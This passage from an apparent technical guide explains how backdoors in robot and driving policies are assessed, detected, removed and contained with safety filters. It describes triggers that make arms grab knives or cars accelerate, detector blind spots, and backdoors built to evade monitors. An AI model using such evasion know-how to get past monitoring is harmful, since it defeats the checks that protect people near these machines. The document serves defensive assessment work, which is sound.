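Time to collision is infinite for two cars travelling 10 cm apart at the same speed, so the smallest gap should be reported too. The worst few runs are more useful than the average, because one run with 0.1 seconds left matters more than many with five seconds left.

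For a robot arm, a rough formula for the force is

$$F\approx v\sqrt{mk}$$

where *v* is the speed at contact, *m* the moving mass and *k* the stiffness of whatever it hits. With a moving mass of 5 kg and an assumed stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a touch at 0.25 m/s gives about 80 newtons, and one at 1 m/s gives about 320. This is only an estimate, and a force sensor on the real arm gives a better figure. *DropVLA* and *SilentDrift* report no forces.

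To measure distance before recovery, the assessor has to define "back on course" beforehand, for example as staying within half a metre of the clean model's path for two seconds. In the driving example with three seconds of acceleration, if both cars started at 15 m/s and the rear car then braked just hard enough, it would travel about 87 metres before matching the front car's speed, with no gap left. Runs that never recover need a separate count, because leaving them out would make the average look better than it is.

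*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds measures for whole routes: the share of the route completed, departures from the road or the route, and the time the car spends blocked. It treats freezing as less severe than leaving the road. That is often right, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a worse crash than one that drifts onto a verge.

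The assessor should also vary how long the same trigger appears. In a simulator, they can show it for 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, starting at different moments of the task, and record the longest exposure from which the machine still recovers. The simulator should include the delay of the real computer and sensors. The 2022 survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* found that most studies of attacks leave out latency and sensor noise. In the three-second example, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay would turn a near miss into a crash.

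## Screening a model and watching for activation

Measuring the harm from a trigger requires knowing the trigger. An owner who doesn't suspect a particular object can search for triggers before deploying the machine, or monitor the policy in operation and intervene when it behaves abnormally. Either approach is much better than running the machine and waiting for a failure.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

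Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one run out of 100,000. If *p* is that rate, the chance of *n* runs without the trigger is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

runs, or about 300,000. At two minutes each, one robot would need 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of work day and night. If the trigger works only 58% of the time, as GoBA's did on OpenVLA, the number rises to about 520,000.

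The tester would also have to recognise the backdoor. In 300,000 runs, a policy that fails 5% of its ordinary runs would fail about 15,000 times, and on average only three runs would contain the trigger. If the backdoor just makes the arm miss, the failures it causes would look like the rest.

The one-in-100,000 rate applies only to accidental triggering. An attacker can put the trigger in front of the robot on its first day of use, so a long clean record is weak evidence about the risk of an attack. Tests that deliberately add objects, words and poses need far fewer runs because they raise *p*, but they cover only the triggers that the tester thinks of.

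### Detectors built for image classifiers

Many backdoor detectors for image classifiers depend on the trigger causing one particular wrong label. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), for example, describes a scanner that assumes the trigger sends any image to the same target class. STRIP, a detector from 2019, alters an input many times and measures how much the predicted label varies, because a trigger tends to keep the label the same.

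A VLA has no single target label, because the attacker's action differs at every step. When GoBA's labelled box is on the table, the arm approaches it, grips it, carries it and lets go, and all these movements also occur in normal work.

A detector can instead learn what normal runs look like and flag anything else, but then it may also flag unfamiliar tasks that contain no trigger. *TMT* (2026), a study of run-time detection for VLAs, fitted several detectors to normal runs of three tasks from LIBERO's Long suite and tested them on the other seven. Deep SVDD, a general anomaly detector, flagged 42.86% of both normal runs and runs with GoBA's trigger. That is three sevenths, so it may have flagged every run of three of the seven new tasks, whether or not the trigger was present.

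STRIP caught 22.6% of the runs with BadVLA's trigger, 4% with GoBA's and 0.8% with DropVLA's. Its scores separated GoBA's triggered runs from normal ones fairly well, but the threshold it had learned from three tasks was wrong for the others. When the researchers gave it normal runs from all the tasks, it caught 80.4% of GoBA's triggered runs and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. STRIP also has to run the policy several times for each image, which was too slow on the researchers' real robot.

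### TMT's two scores

TMT proposes a monitor that uses the policy's internal calculations, so the owner needs access to the model, not just its outputs. A VLA turns the image and instruction into *tokens*, each a long list of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers.

The owner first records the suspect policy at work without any trigger. These runs can include failures. One small network then learns what the tokens normally look like when they enter the stack. In training, the software mixes the tokens *X* with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise minus the tokens. In operation there is no added noise, and because noise averages zero, the best prediction is −*X*. The *token score* is what remains when the prediction *f* is added to the tokens:

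$$s=\frac{\lVert X+f(X;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

*N* is the number of tokens, *d* is the length of each list, and *c*, the average of the tokens from the previous image, gives the network some context. The remainder is close to zero for familiar tokens and larger for unfamiliar ones.

A second network learns how the tokens normally change from one layer to the next. The *layer score* is the network's prediction error on the tokens it predicts worst. Other normal runs determine a threshold for each score, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. Fitting the monitor requires neither the trigger nor a clean reference model.

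The table gives results for OpenVLA-OFT on tasks the monitor was not fitted to. The delay is the average number of times the policy took a new image between the trigger's appearance and the alarm, counting only runs with an alarm.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs flagged | False stops in 200 tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | About 1 | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | About 17 | 0.3 |
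| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | None observed | 5.7 |

These rates apply only if the monitor has already encountered the trigger once. The layer score covers only one pair of adjacent layers, and TMT chooses that pair after both scores have confirmed a suspicious run on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, the token score alone caught every BadVLA run but only 15.2% of DropVLA's and 0.6% of GoBA's. A robot that first encounters the trigger during an unfamiliar task could therefore be almost unprotected.

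The delay also limits what an alarm can prevent. If the robot takes a new image every 0.8 seconds, a delay of 5.7 images lasts about four and a half seconds. A dropped glass hits the floor well before then, so against DropVLA the alarm would mostly help explain the breakage afterwards. The alarm came much sooner for GoBA, usually before the arm could have carried the wrong object far.

TMT was also tested on a real WidowX arm controlled by π0.5. In one demonstration, the arm had been told to put a carrot in a pot, but the trigger, an aubergine, made it pick up a knife. TMT was fitted to two tasks and tested on two others, where it caught every triggered run and flagged no normal ones. However, RND, a much simpler anomaly detector from 2018 that used only the robot's joint and gripper state, did equally well. The reported percentages suggest that there were about 60 normal runs. Having no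 false alarms in that many runs would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5%, or ten false stops in 200 tasks.

### What false alarms cost

At GoBA's rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 200 tasks a day would make about 17 false stops. If someone needed five minutes to check each one, that would take nearly an hour and a half. As with PROTEA's plan checker, the rarity of real triggers makes this worse. If a trigger appeared in one task out of 1,000, there would be about 100 false stops for every real one.

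The 8.6% false-alarm rate may be unusually high. With the same kind of attack on π0.5, TMT flagged none of the normal runs and caught 87.7% of the triggered ones. When the researchers fitted the OpenVLA-OFT monitor to normal runs of all the tasks, its false-alarm rate for GoBA fell to 0.6%, about one stop a day, and detection rose to 95.4%. A factory with a fixed set of tasks can get close to this by recording normal runs of each one, but that isn't possible for a household robot that gets new requests every day.

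DropVLA's result of zero false stops also needs some caution. The reported percentages fit a test of 250 normal runs, and zero false stops in 250 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or two a day. All the models in these tests had backdoors, so the results don't show how often TMT would interrupt a clean model.

A higher threshold would cause fewer false stops but more missed triggers. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a stop. An arm that pauses over an empty table loses a few minutes, whereas a car that brakes on a motorway may cause a crash. For a car, a false-stop rate of 0.57% per journey could be too high.

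### TrustVLA and painting out the trigger

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also tries to let the robot finish its task. The monitor calculates how uncertain the model is about each part of the image at each layer. This uncertainty varies across the image in normal runs, but the trigger made it almost uniform in the backdoored models examined. The monitor combines several such signs into a score and sets the threshold from clean runs.

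When the score is too high, the software looks for the cause:

1. It lists small regions of the image that receive more of the model's attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole.
2. It hides each region in turn and recalculates the score.
3. It accepts a region as the trigger only if hiding it brings the score back to normal. The region can cover at most about 6% of the image.
4. It fills the region in to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy.

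If no region passes, the system reports that it can't repair the image, and the robot should stop. Hiding the regions is necessary because a clean model also attends strongly to some objects, such as the cup it has to pick up.

Fu and colleagues tested the monitor against two backdoors, BadVLA and one that Zhou and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning. For each backdoor, they ran 500 normal and 500 triggered trials on each of four LIBERO suites. The monitor raised no false alarms in the normal runs. It caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for the other backdoor. No triggered run succeeded without the defence. With it, the average success rate was 90.2% for BadVLA and 93.7% for the other backdoor. Supplying BadVLA's true trigger position raised its success rate to 96.1%, so most of its remaining failures came from finding or covering the wrong region.

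TrustVLA's false-alarm rate depends on the number of clean runs used to set the threshold. In a separate test on stored measurements, it gave false alarms in 17.2% of normal cases with five clean samples and 2.5% with 40. Monitoring took 6 to 21 milliseconds for each normal image, while the policy took about 110.

On a real arm controlled by π0.5, a purple block was the trigger, and each figure in the table is out of 30 runs.

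| Condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Blocks onto a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored model, trigger present | 1 | 1 |
| Same, with TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored most of the lost performance in both tasks. In the strawberry task, a buyer would also have a simpler warning sign, because the backdoored model did much worse than the clean one before any trigger appeared.

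TrustVLA assumes that the trigger is small and visible. It can't paint out a word in the instruction or an unusual starting pose, and if the trigger is an upside-down cup that the robot has to pick up, painting it out removes the object of the task. TrustVLA also did badly when the TMT researchers tested it on GoBA, catching 18% of triggered runs and flagging 50.9% of normal ones. Their version matched Fu and colleagues' good results on BadVLA, so the poor result is probably not due to a faulty reimplementation. GoBA makes the arm carry out an orderly task with a real object, which may leave fewer traces inside the model than the disrupted movement that BadVLA causes.

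An earlier method, from *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, February 2026), also finds and repaints suspicious image regions, and it has a similar weakness. The paper compared it with six other methods on real robots, with 30 runs per task. When the trigger was a checkerboard, the method cut the share of triggered runs that led to the attacker's unsafe action from at least 90% to between 3% and 13%. DeDe, a defence originally made for image models, left it between 20% and 63%. But the method was less effective against a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene and is probably closer to what a real attacker would choose.

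### Why compression, noise and fine-tuning left BadVLA in place

Compressing an image or adding noise changes its fine detail but leaves a mug recognisable, so the mug still triggers BadVLA's backdoor. Fu and colleagues retested both defences, and the backdoored models still failed every triggered run.

Changing the weights didn't work well either. Fu and colleagues compared the suspect model with its clean base model and reset the 20% of modules that had changed most. BadVLA's trigger still cut normal success by 99.9%, and the other backdoor's trigger cut it by 60.1%. Pruning, which removes suspicious parts of the network, ruined the model. The pruned model failed all 500 normal runs in the one complete pair of tests.

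Ordinary fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place because clean training images don't contain the trigger, so the training never penalises the wrong response to it. The evidence conflicts on how much of BadVLA survives. BadVLA reports that the trigger still made nearly every run fail after training on another task suite. Zhou and colleagues, however, measured an average attack success rate of 31.7% on LIBERO after clean fine-tuning, which is still too high for a robot that handles knives. The studies may have trained for different lengths of time or changed different parts of the model.

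The title of a paper in the Findings of ACL 2026 could lead an assessor to count it among the defences. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call it a "Tuning Framework against Backdoor Attacks", but ATAAT is itself an attack and doesn't harden training. Its useful part for a defender is a test of existing defences against one version of the backdoor. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 94.5% of triggered runs. The remaining rates were:

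| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Image compression | 91.6% |
| Added noise | 87.9% |
| RoboGuard, safety rules for robots controlled by language models | 78.5% |
| Pruning | 73.4% |
| SafeVLA, safety training for VLAs | 65.3% |
| Circuit Breakers, which cuts off abnormal internal activity | 45.2% |

Monitoring the model's internals worked best here too, but the attack still succeeded nearly half the time. Chen and colleagues also found that STRIP and activation clustering mistook many normal robot movements for backdoors. They tested only one split of tasks and mainly one model, so the ranking of defenses may not hold for other tasks or models.

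### Removing a known backdoor

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor without a clean model. It uses *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The owner makes two copies of the backdoored policy and freezes one as the teacher. Two identical simulated scenes then run side by side, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher receives only the scene without the trigger, and both simulated robots carry out its actions, so the two sets of images differ only in the trigger. The student learns to give the teacher's normal action for both:

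$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi_\psi(o)-\pi(o)\rVert^2+\lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o)-\pi(o)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here π is the teacher, π with the subscript ψ is the student, *o* is the observation without the trigger, and *õ* is the same observation with the trigger. The left-hand term preserves normal skill, and the right-hand term replaces the attacker's behaviour. The table gives task success on LIBERO's Long suite. The researchers call these results preliminary.

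| Backdoor | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After, no trigger | After, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

The owner has to know the trigger and be able to reproduce it, so the method can't clean a model that is only suspected of having a backdoor. A second, unknown trigger could survive the procedure. The tests also don't show whether a trigger that looks slightly different would still work.

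*VLA-Forget* (2026), a method for making VLAs forget unwanted behaviour, is based on the finding that changing only the vision part or only the language part is often not enough, because the link to the harmful movement can remain in the other parts. The paper describes the method as approximate and says it doesn't certify that the behaviour has been removed.

### An order of work

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision-language models, recommends combining data cleaning, checks of internal representations, robust training and monitoring during operation. It doesn't test the combination, but the results above support using more than one check, since each misses some kind of backdoor.

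Data review comes first, because removing bad demonstrations before training keeps them from planting a backdoor. The reviewer has to check every demonstration, since spot checks easily miss a few bad ones. In Huang and colleagues' study of 1% poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training, OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered runs on LIBERO's Spatial suite and still succeeded in 95.2% of normal runs. Even if the dataset is clean, a model that someone else trained may still have a backdoor.

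Screening before deployment tests the suspect model and a clean reference model on the objects, words and poses from the earlier checks. A monitor can speed up the search because it can score images without moving a robot. Fu and colleagues measured about 0.11 seconds per image for OpenVLA, and at that speed one computer could score 300,000 simulated images in about nine hours. The tester can then try high-scoring scenes in closed loop. Image scoring wouldn't find a trigger that depends on a long sequence of events.

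The owner should next fit the run-time monitor to normal runs of every task in the place where the robot will work. The owner cannot easily confirm that these runs contain no trigger. If the trigger is a cup that always stands on the bench, the monitor learns to treat it as normal. Changing the surrounding objects between runs, and checking what the arm did in each, reduces this risk. Work from late 2026, including *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, reports backdoors designed to lower detection rates, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that a model is clean.

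Before the robot starts work, the owner should decide how it will respond to an alarm. It might stop, slow down or hand over to a backup controller, whichever is safest at that moment. The software should save the monitor's scores along with the sensor recording and the model file. An assessor can then run the same images through the policy with the suspect object painted out. If the action returns to normal, no robot should use that model file until someone has explained the difference.

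If the alarm was false, the owner can add the run to the monitor's normal data, but only after a person has reviewed it. Automatic updates would let an attacker show the trigger repeatedly until the monitor classified it as normal. If the alarm was real and the owner repairs the model by self-distillation, the repaired model needs the full screening again before it is redeployed.

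## Limiting the damage with safety filters and redundant sensors

A monitor that watches for backdoor activation can miss it or raise the alarm too late, so the owner also needs to limit what the policy can do. A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each commanded action and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. Engineers use the broader term *runtime assurance* for any design that monitors an untrusted controller in operation and can take control from it.

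### Checking an action without knowing its cause

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this system, Auto GCAS, as its main example. Auto GCAS kept predicting the path a recovery would take and acted when that path came too close to the ground, without measuring whether the pilot was awake.

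A safety filter can treat a backdoored policy as it would an unconscious pilot. It needs the command and the machine's state, but not the reason for the command, so it works the same way for a trigger nobody has thought of. The owner can also replace the policy without verifying the filter again. But Hobbs and colleagues intend such a system to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

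### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it for machines that run on large pretrained models. It has four parts:

- The *untrusted controller* does the work. Here it is the policy that may have a backdoor.
- The *backup controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it is safe. It may do nothing but brake.
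- The *monitor* measures the state of the machine and its surroundings.
- The *switching rule* determines which controller acts.

The rule must check more than whether the machine is safe now. A car heading for a wall 60 cm away at 160 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers call a state *recoverable* if the backup, starting there, can keep the machine safe from then on. Before each step, the rule predicts the next state under the proposed command. If that state is recoverable, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

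A machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the monitor passes only commands that lead to another recoverable state and the backup by definition keeps the machine in such states. This guarantee requires the monitor to measure the state correctly, the prediction to be accurate and the backup to work. It does not depend on how the untrusted controller behaves, so it also holds if that controller is backdoored.

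### Black-Box Simplex and the F-16 simulations

Proving that a backup is safe can be difficult, particularly if it is also a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking each backup plan as the machine runs:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a series of commands meant to bring the machine to safety.
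3. A decision module simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe, such as parked at the roadside.
4. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

The theorem guarantees safety whatever either controller outputs, provided that the decision module is correct, its model of the machine is accurate and the machine starts with a safe plan. The guarantee would hold even if both controllers had backdoors, which could help a buyer who got both from the same supplier. A module that rejected every new plan would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the decision module never interferes if all three parts work as well as possible.

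They tested the design on simulated F-16s that flew towards one another across a circle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The decision module had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
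| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the margin to the limit was half a foot. The decision module apparently used the same aircraft model as the simulation, so its predictions were as accurate as possible. With real aircraft, a small error in the model could have led them to violate the limit.

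Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single laptop simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run under four times faster than real time, so checking a plan longer than about seven seconds would take more than the two seconds between decisions. The aircraft would still be safe on their stored plans, but they might never get new ones.

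### Neural Simplex and the ground rover

In the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for handing control back and a way to retrain the untrusted network while the backup is in charge. During retraining, the network still proposes commands, which a simulator tests. Commands that would leave the recoverable states receive a large penalty.

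Their main test was a simulated rover, 20 cm wide, that had to reach a target among round obstacles. It had 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum braking rate of 1.6 m/s². The backup took over unless the smallest sensor reading was at least

$$0.2+\frac{v^2}{2\times1.6}+0.01$$

metres, where *v* is the predicted speed after the next step. The terms are a safety distance, the braking distance and an allowance for obstacles between two sensors. At top speed, this comes to 0.41 metres. Control went back to the network only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which kept the two controllers from switching back and forth.

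The backup had to intervene in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, the number of runs in which its commands would have triggered the backup fell from 100 to eight, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

None of these networks had a backdoor. Retraining could weaken a backdoor only if the trigger appeared and the resulting command caused a switch, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably survive. Retraining also creates a new way to plant a backdoor, because anyone who can stage situations around the rover can influence its training data. An owner who uses this method should keep a copy of each retrained version and screen it again. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on retraining, so the owner can skip that step.

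### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt. The policy has full control until the last moment, and then the car brakes as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* allows a filter to adjust the command gradually. The engineer defines a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. The filter accepts a command *u* only if

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\;\ge\;0$$

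Here *f* describes how the state changes by itself, and *g* describes how the command changes it. The left-hand product is therefore the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*, so the condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge, and the machine can't cross. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition.

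For a car at speed *v* with a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, a suitable function is the distance left over after full braking at rate *B*:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2B}$$

If α(*h*) is simply *h* per second, the condition limits the acceleration to *B*(*h*/*v* − 1). Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s² and receives a command to accelerate at 3 m/s². With the obstacle 40 metres away, the filter reduces the command to 2.5 m/s². At 25 metres and the same speed, it brakes at 3.5 m/s², and at 18.75 metres it brakes fully. (This leaves out any delay in the brakes.)

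The distance *d* alone wouldn't work as *h*, because acceleration affects distance only through speed, so the condition wouldn't limit the command.

The guarantee holds if the car starts with *h* at zero or above, the filter uses the correct state and equations of motion, and the car can always carry out some command that meets the condition. In this example, full braking always meets it. Hobbs and colleagues also give a version for imperfect models, in which the condition must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. A wider range makes the filter intervene earlier.

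### Shields built from logical rules

Some rules are easier to write as logic than as distances. A warehouse operator might require that a robot and a person never occupy the same junction:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,(\text{robot in } J\;\wedge\;\text{person in } J)$$

**G** means "always" and ¬ means "not". A *shield* is a filter that a program builds from such a rule. The program divides the warehouse into cells and marks every combination of positions that breaks the rule. It then works backwards to mark the combinations from which a person's next move could make a violation unavoidable. The shield blocks any action that leads to a marked combination, and the policy can take any other action. Zheng and colleagues see shields and Simplex switching as complementary, with a shield to correct single actions and a switch for more serious problems.

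The guarantee covers only the movements the program allowed for. If the program assumes that people move one cell per step and someone runs two, the robot may break the rule. Phan and colleagues point out that these shields need a finite number of states and actions, which also limits their size. With 400 cells, one robot and one person have 160,000 combinations, a second person raises that to 64 million, and four people raise it to about ten trillion.

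### A car that accelerates towards an obstacle

To see what a filter can and can't do, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead when a trigger makes the policy accelerate at 3 m/s². The filter uses the Simplex rule, with full braking at 6 m/s² as the backup. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, so the filter has to act when the gap shrinks to

$$d=0.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 6}$$

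The filter's last chance to prevent a collision comes after about 0.55 seconds, when the car is travelling at 16.6 m/s and is 31.4 metres from the obstacle. The car covers 8.3 metres before the brakes respond and 23.1 metres while braking, and stops just before the obstacle. If the filter checks ten times a second, it has to intervene at the 0.5-second check, because the next one comes too late.

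The calculation assumes that the filter cuts the throttle at once and the speed stays constant during the delay. The table shows what happens if this or another assumption is wrong.

| What differs from the filter's assumptions | When the filter acts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 s | No impact |
| A poisoned detector places the obstacle 1.5 m too far away | 0.60 s | 4.2 m/s |
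| A wet road allows braking at only 5 m/s² | 0.55 s | 6.8 m/s |
| The car keeps accelerating during the brake delay | 0.55 s | 7.5 m/s |
| A poisoned detector has erased the obstacle | Never | 21.6 m/s |

### Where the protection fails

In the last row, the filter works as designed but receives a wrong estimate of the state, an empty road. The car reaches the obstacle after 2.2 seconds at 21.6 m/s, just as it would with no filter. A shrunken bounding box is less dangerous but can also defeat the filter. The 1.5 metres in the table matches the example given for shrunken boxes in camera-LiDAR detectors. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the scene description that a monitor relies on.

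**A wrong model of the machine.** On the wet road, the detector and the policy's command are the same as before, but the filter overestimates how hard the car can brake. If it had assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s², it would have intervened after 0.38 seconds and avoided the collision. However, the car would then also brake earlier on dry roads, unless it could measure the road's grip.

Errors in a safety filter's model of the car matter more when the policy is backdoored. A clean policy seldom takes the car close to the limit, so a small error may go unnoticed for years, but a backdoored policy that keeps accelerating takes it there every time the trigger appears. The safety margins should therefore allow for the worst road conditions, load and tyre wear that the owner expects.

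A safety filter can miss harm that its rule doesn't describe. A collision filter wouldn't have stopped the arm that cut a toy hand, because the same movement is correct when there is an apple on the board. A rule such as "never bring the blade within 10 cm of a hand" would stop it, but the filter would then need a reliable hand detector, which attackers could also target. The congestion attack on the ring road is similar, because braking hard on a clear road breaks no rule against collisions and most filters treat braking as the safe choice.

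Rules on speed, force and position cover fewer cases but are harder for an attacker to evade. A filter can enforce a speed limit using only an arm's joint sensors, whatever the policy outputs, and this also limits the contact force. For a VLA that outputs action chunks, the filter has to check every movement in the chunk. It should also check the resulting position, to catch a slow drift like SilentDrift's.

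### Sensors that don't share a backdoor

To keep a car from hitting an obstacle that a backdoor has erased from the detector's output, the filter needs information from a source the attacker couldn't influence. Radar and ultrasonic sensors measure distance without a camera. A second detector, trained on separate data, can check the first. The geometric check for missing LiDAR boxes can also run in the car, and it has no training data to poison. The simulated rover's switching rule already uses raw distance readings, with no learned detector involved.

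The independent source also has to detect the obstacle from far enough away, which in the example means at least 31.4 metres. If the only backup were parking sensors with a range of five metres, the car would already be travelling at 20.9 m/s when they detected the obstacle, and would hit it 0.24 seconds later, before the brakes could act.

Two detectors back each other up only if they fail independently. If each misses 1% of obstacles, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases. If a trigger makes one of them miss 90%, both miss the obstacle in 0.9% of cases, which is worse but still fairly rare. If both have learned the same backdoor, both miss it in at least 81% of cases.

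Networks with different designs can still share a backdoor if they are trained on the same data. Han and colleagues trained four lane detectors with quite different designs on the same poisoned images, and all four learned to respond to the cones. A backdoor can also spread between sensors. If a developer uses the boxes from a LiDAR detector as labels for the camera images, any car the LiDAR detector misses will also be unlabelled in the camera detector's training data. A common pretrained checkpoint, labelling contractor or simulator can also introduce the same backdoor into both channels. An assessor can list each channel's outside sources, as for the policy itself, and look for any that appear in both lists.

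The system also needs a rule for disagreements:

| Rule for braking | What an attacker must poison to hide an obstacle | What an attacker must poison to cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an obstacle | Both | One |
| Both channels report it | One | Both |
| Two of three channels report it | Two | Two |

For a car, stopping when any one of three sensors detects an obstacle is usually the better choice at low speed, where a false stop does little harm. On a motorway, requiring two of the three to agree may be safer. Attacks on camera-LiDAR detectors showed that a single network combining the sensors doesn't provide this protection.

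### Tests against policies that misbehave

Very few published studies seem to have tested safety filters around a policy with a known backdoor. In the closest result from the VLA work, Chen and colleagues tested their attack against RoboGuard's safety rules, and it still worked in most triggered runs. RoboGuard doesn't predict the robot's motion as a Simplex monitor does, so this result is weak evidence about the filters described here.

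Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, protected a neural network that controls the voltage of solar panels in a simulated local grid. They derived the rule for switching to the backup controller from a barrier function like the one above and proved that it keeps the system safe under their model. They also report that the backup took over in time when they altered the network's inputs to provoke dangerous commands. However, the network had no backdoor, and the attack produced a dangerous command in at most 0.008% of attempts, so it was a weak test of the filter.

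A second experiment is a more useful model for assessors. Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a crude controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the backup after an average of 127.4 control steps. Without the switch, the voltage would have left the safe range after an average of 130.2. The difference was about nine milliseconds, so the filter didn't interfere much earlier than necessary, but a slow computer or network connection could have used up that time.

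An assessor can test the safety filter on a car or robot arm in the same way, without knowing the trigger. Because the filter's guarantee is supposed to hold for any controller, the assessor can substitute one that always accelerates, one that steers towards the nearest obstacle and one that outputs random commands. The assessor should run these tests in a simulator first, then on a closed track with soft obstacles, and repeat them with a wet surface, a full load and an added computing delay. The assessor should also delete objects from the detector's output to check whether data from the independent sensors actually reaches the filter.

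### Needless interventions and minimal-risk stops

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. To find out when the system should step in, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that it should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

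If a car's filter brakes hard at 15 m/s without need, a driver following at the same speed who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 22.5 metres to avoid a crash. An attacker could also exploit the filter with a trigger that makes the policy misbehave just enough for the filter to stop the car in a tunnel. The assessment should therefore include false stops as a possible attack result, along with collisions.

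A *minimal-risk stop* is a manoeuvre that brings the machine to the state with the least remaining danger. For a car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the side of the road and stopping. An aircraft can't stop, so it may circle at a safe height. A robot arm can usually freeze in place, but not if it is pressing on someone or holding a pan of hot oil over a person's lap. The owner has to choose the stop for each situation in advance, and the filter has to recognise the situation. The car also has to reach the roadside without help from the suspect policy, so the backup needs its own estimate of where the lane and the other vehicles are.

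If a part that Auto GCAS relies on fails, the system doesn't intervene, because wrong data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. That is sensible when an alert pilot is flying. In a driverless vehicle whose policy may be backdoored, a failed sensor should instead trigger a minimal-risk stop. Otherwise an attacker could remove the protection by disabling a sensor.

The owner must also decide when the policy gets control back. The rover's rule returns control as soon as there is enough space, so if the trigger is still in view, the policy will accelerate and the filter will brake again and again. After an intervention that nobody can explain, it is safer to keep the backup in control until a person has checked what happened, even though the machine stands idle.

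The software should record each intervention by the safety filter as it would an alarm from an activation monitor. Repeated interventions near the same object or during the same manoeuvre may indicate a backdoor trigger.

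## Showing the evidence under safety standards and regulations

A manufacturer that has screened its policy and put a filter around it still has to convince an approval authority, a customer or an insurer, who will mostly ask which standards the manufacturer followed. That question has no simple answer for backdoors, because safety engineers and security engineers work from different standards, and a planted backdoor falls partly under both.

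### An attack that looks like poor performance

Safety standards cover machines that break or aren't good enough for their task, while security standards cover attacks on them. A backdoor begins as an attack, perhaps years before anyone drives the car, but when it is triggered, it looks like a weak model's mistake.

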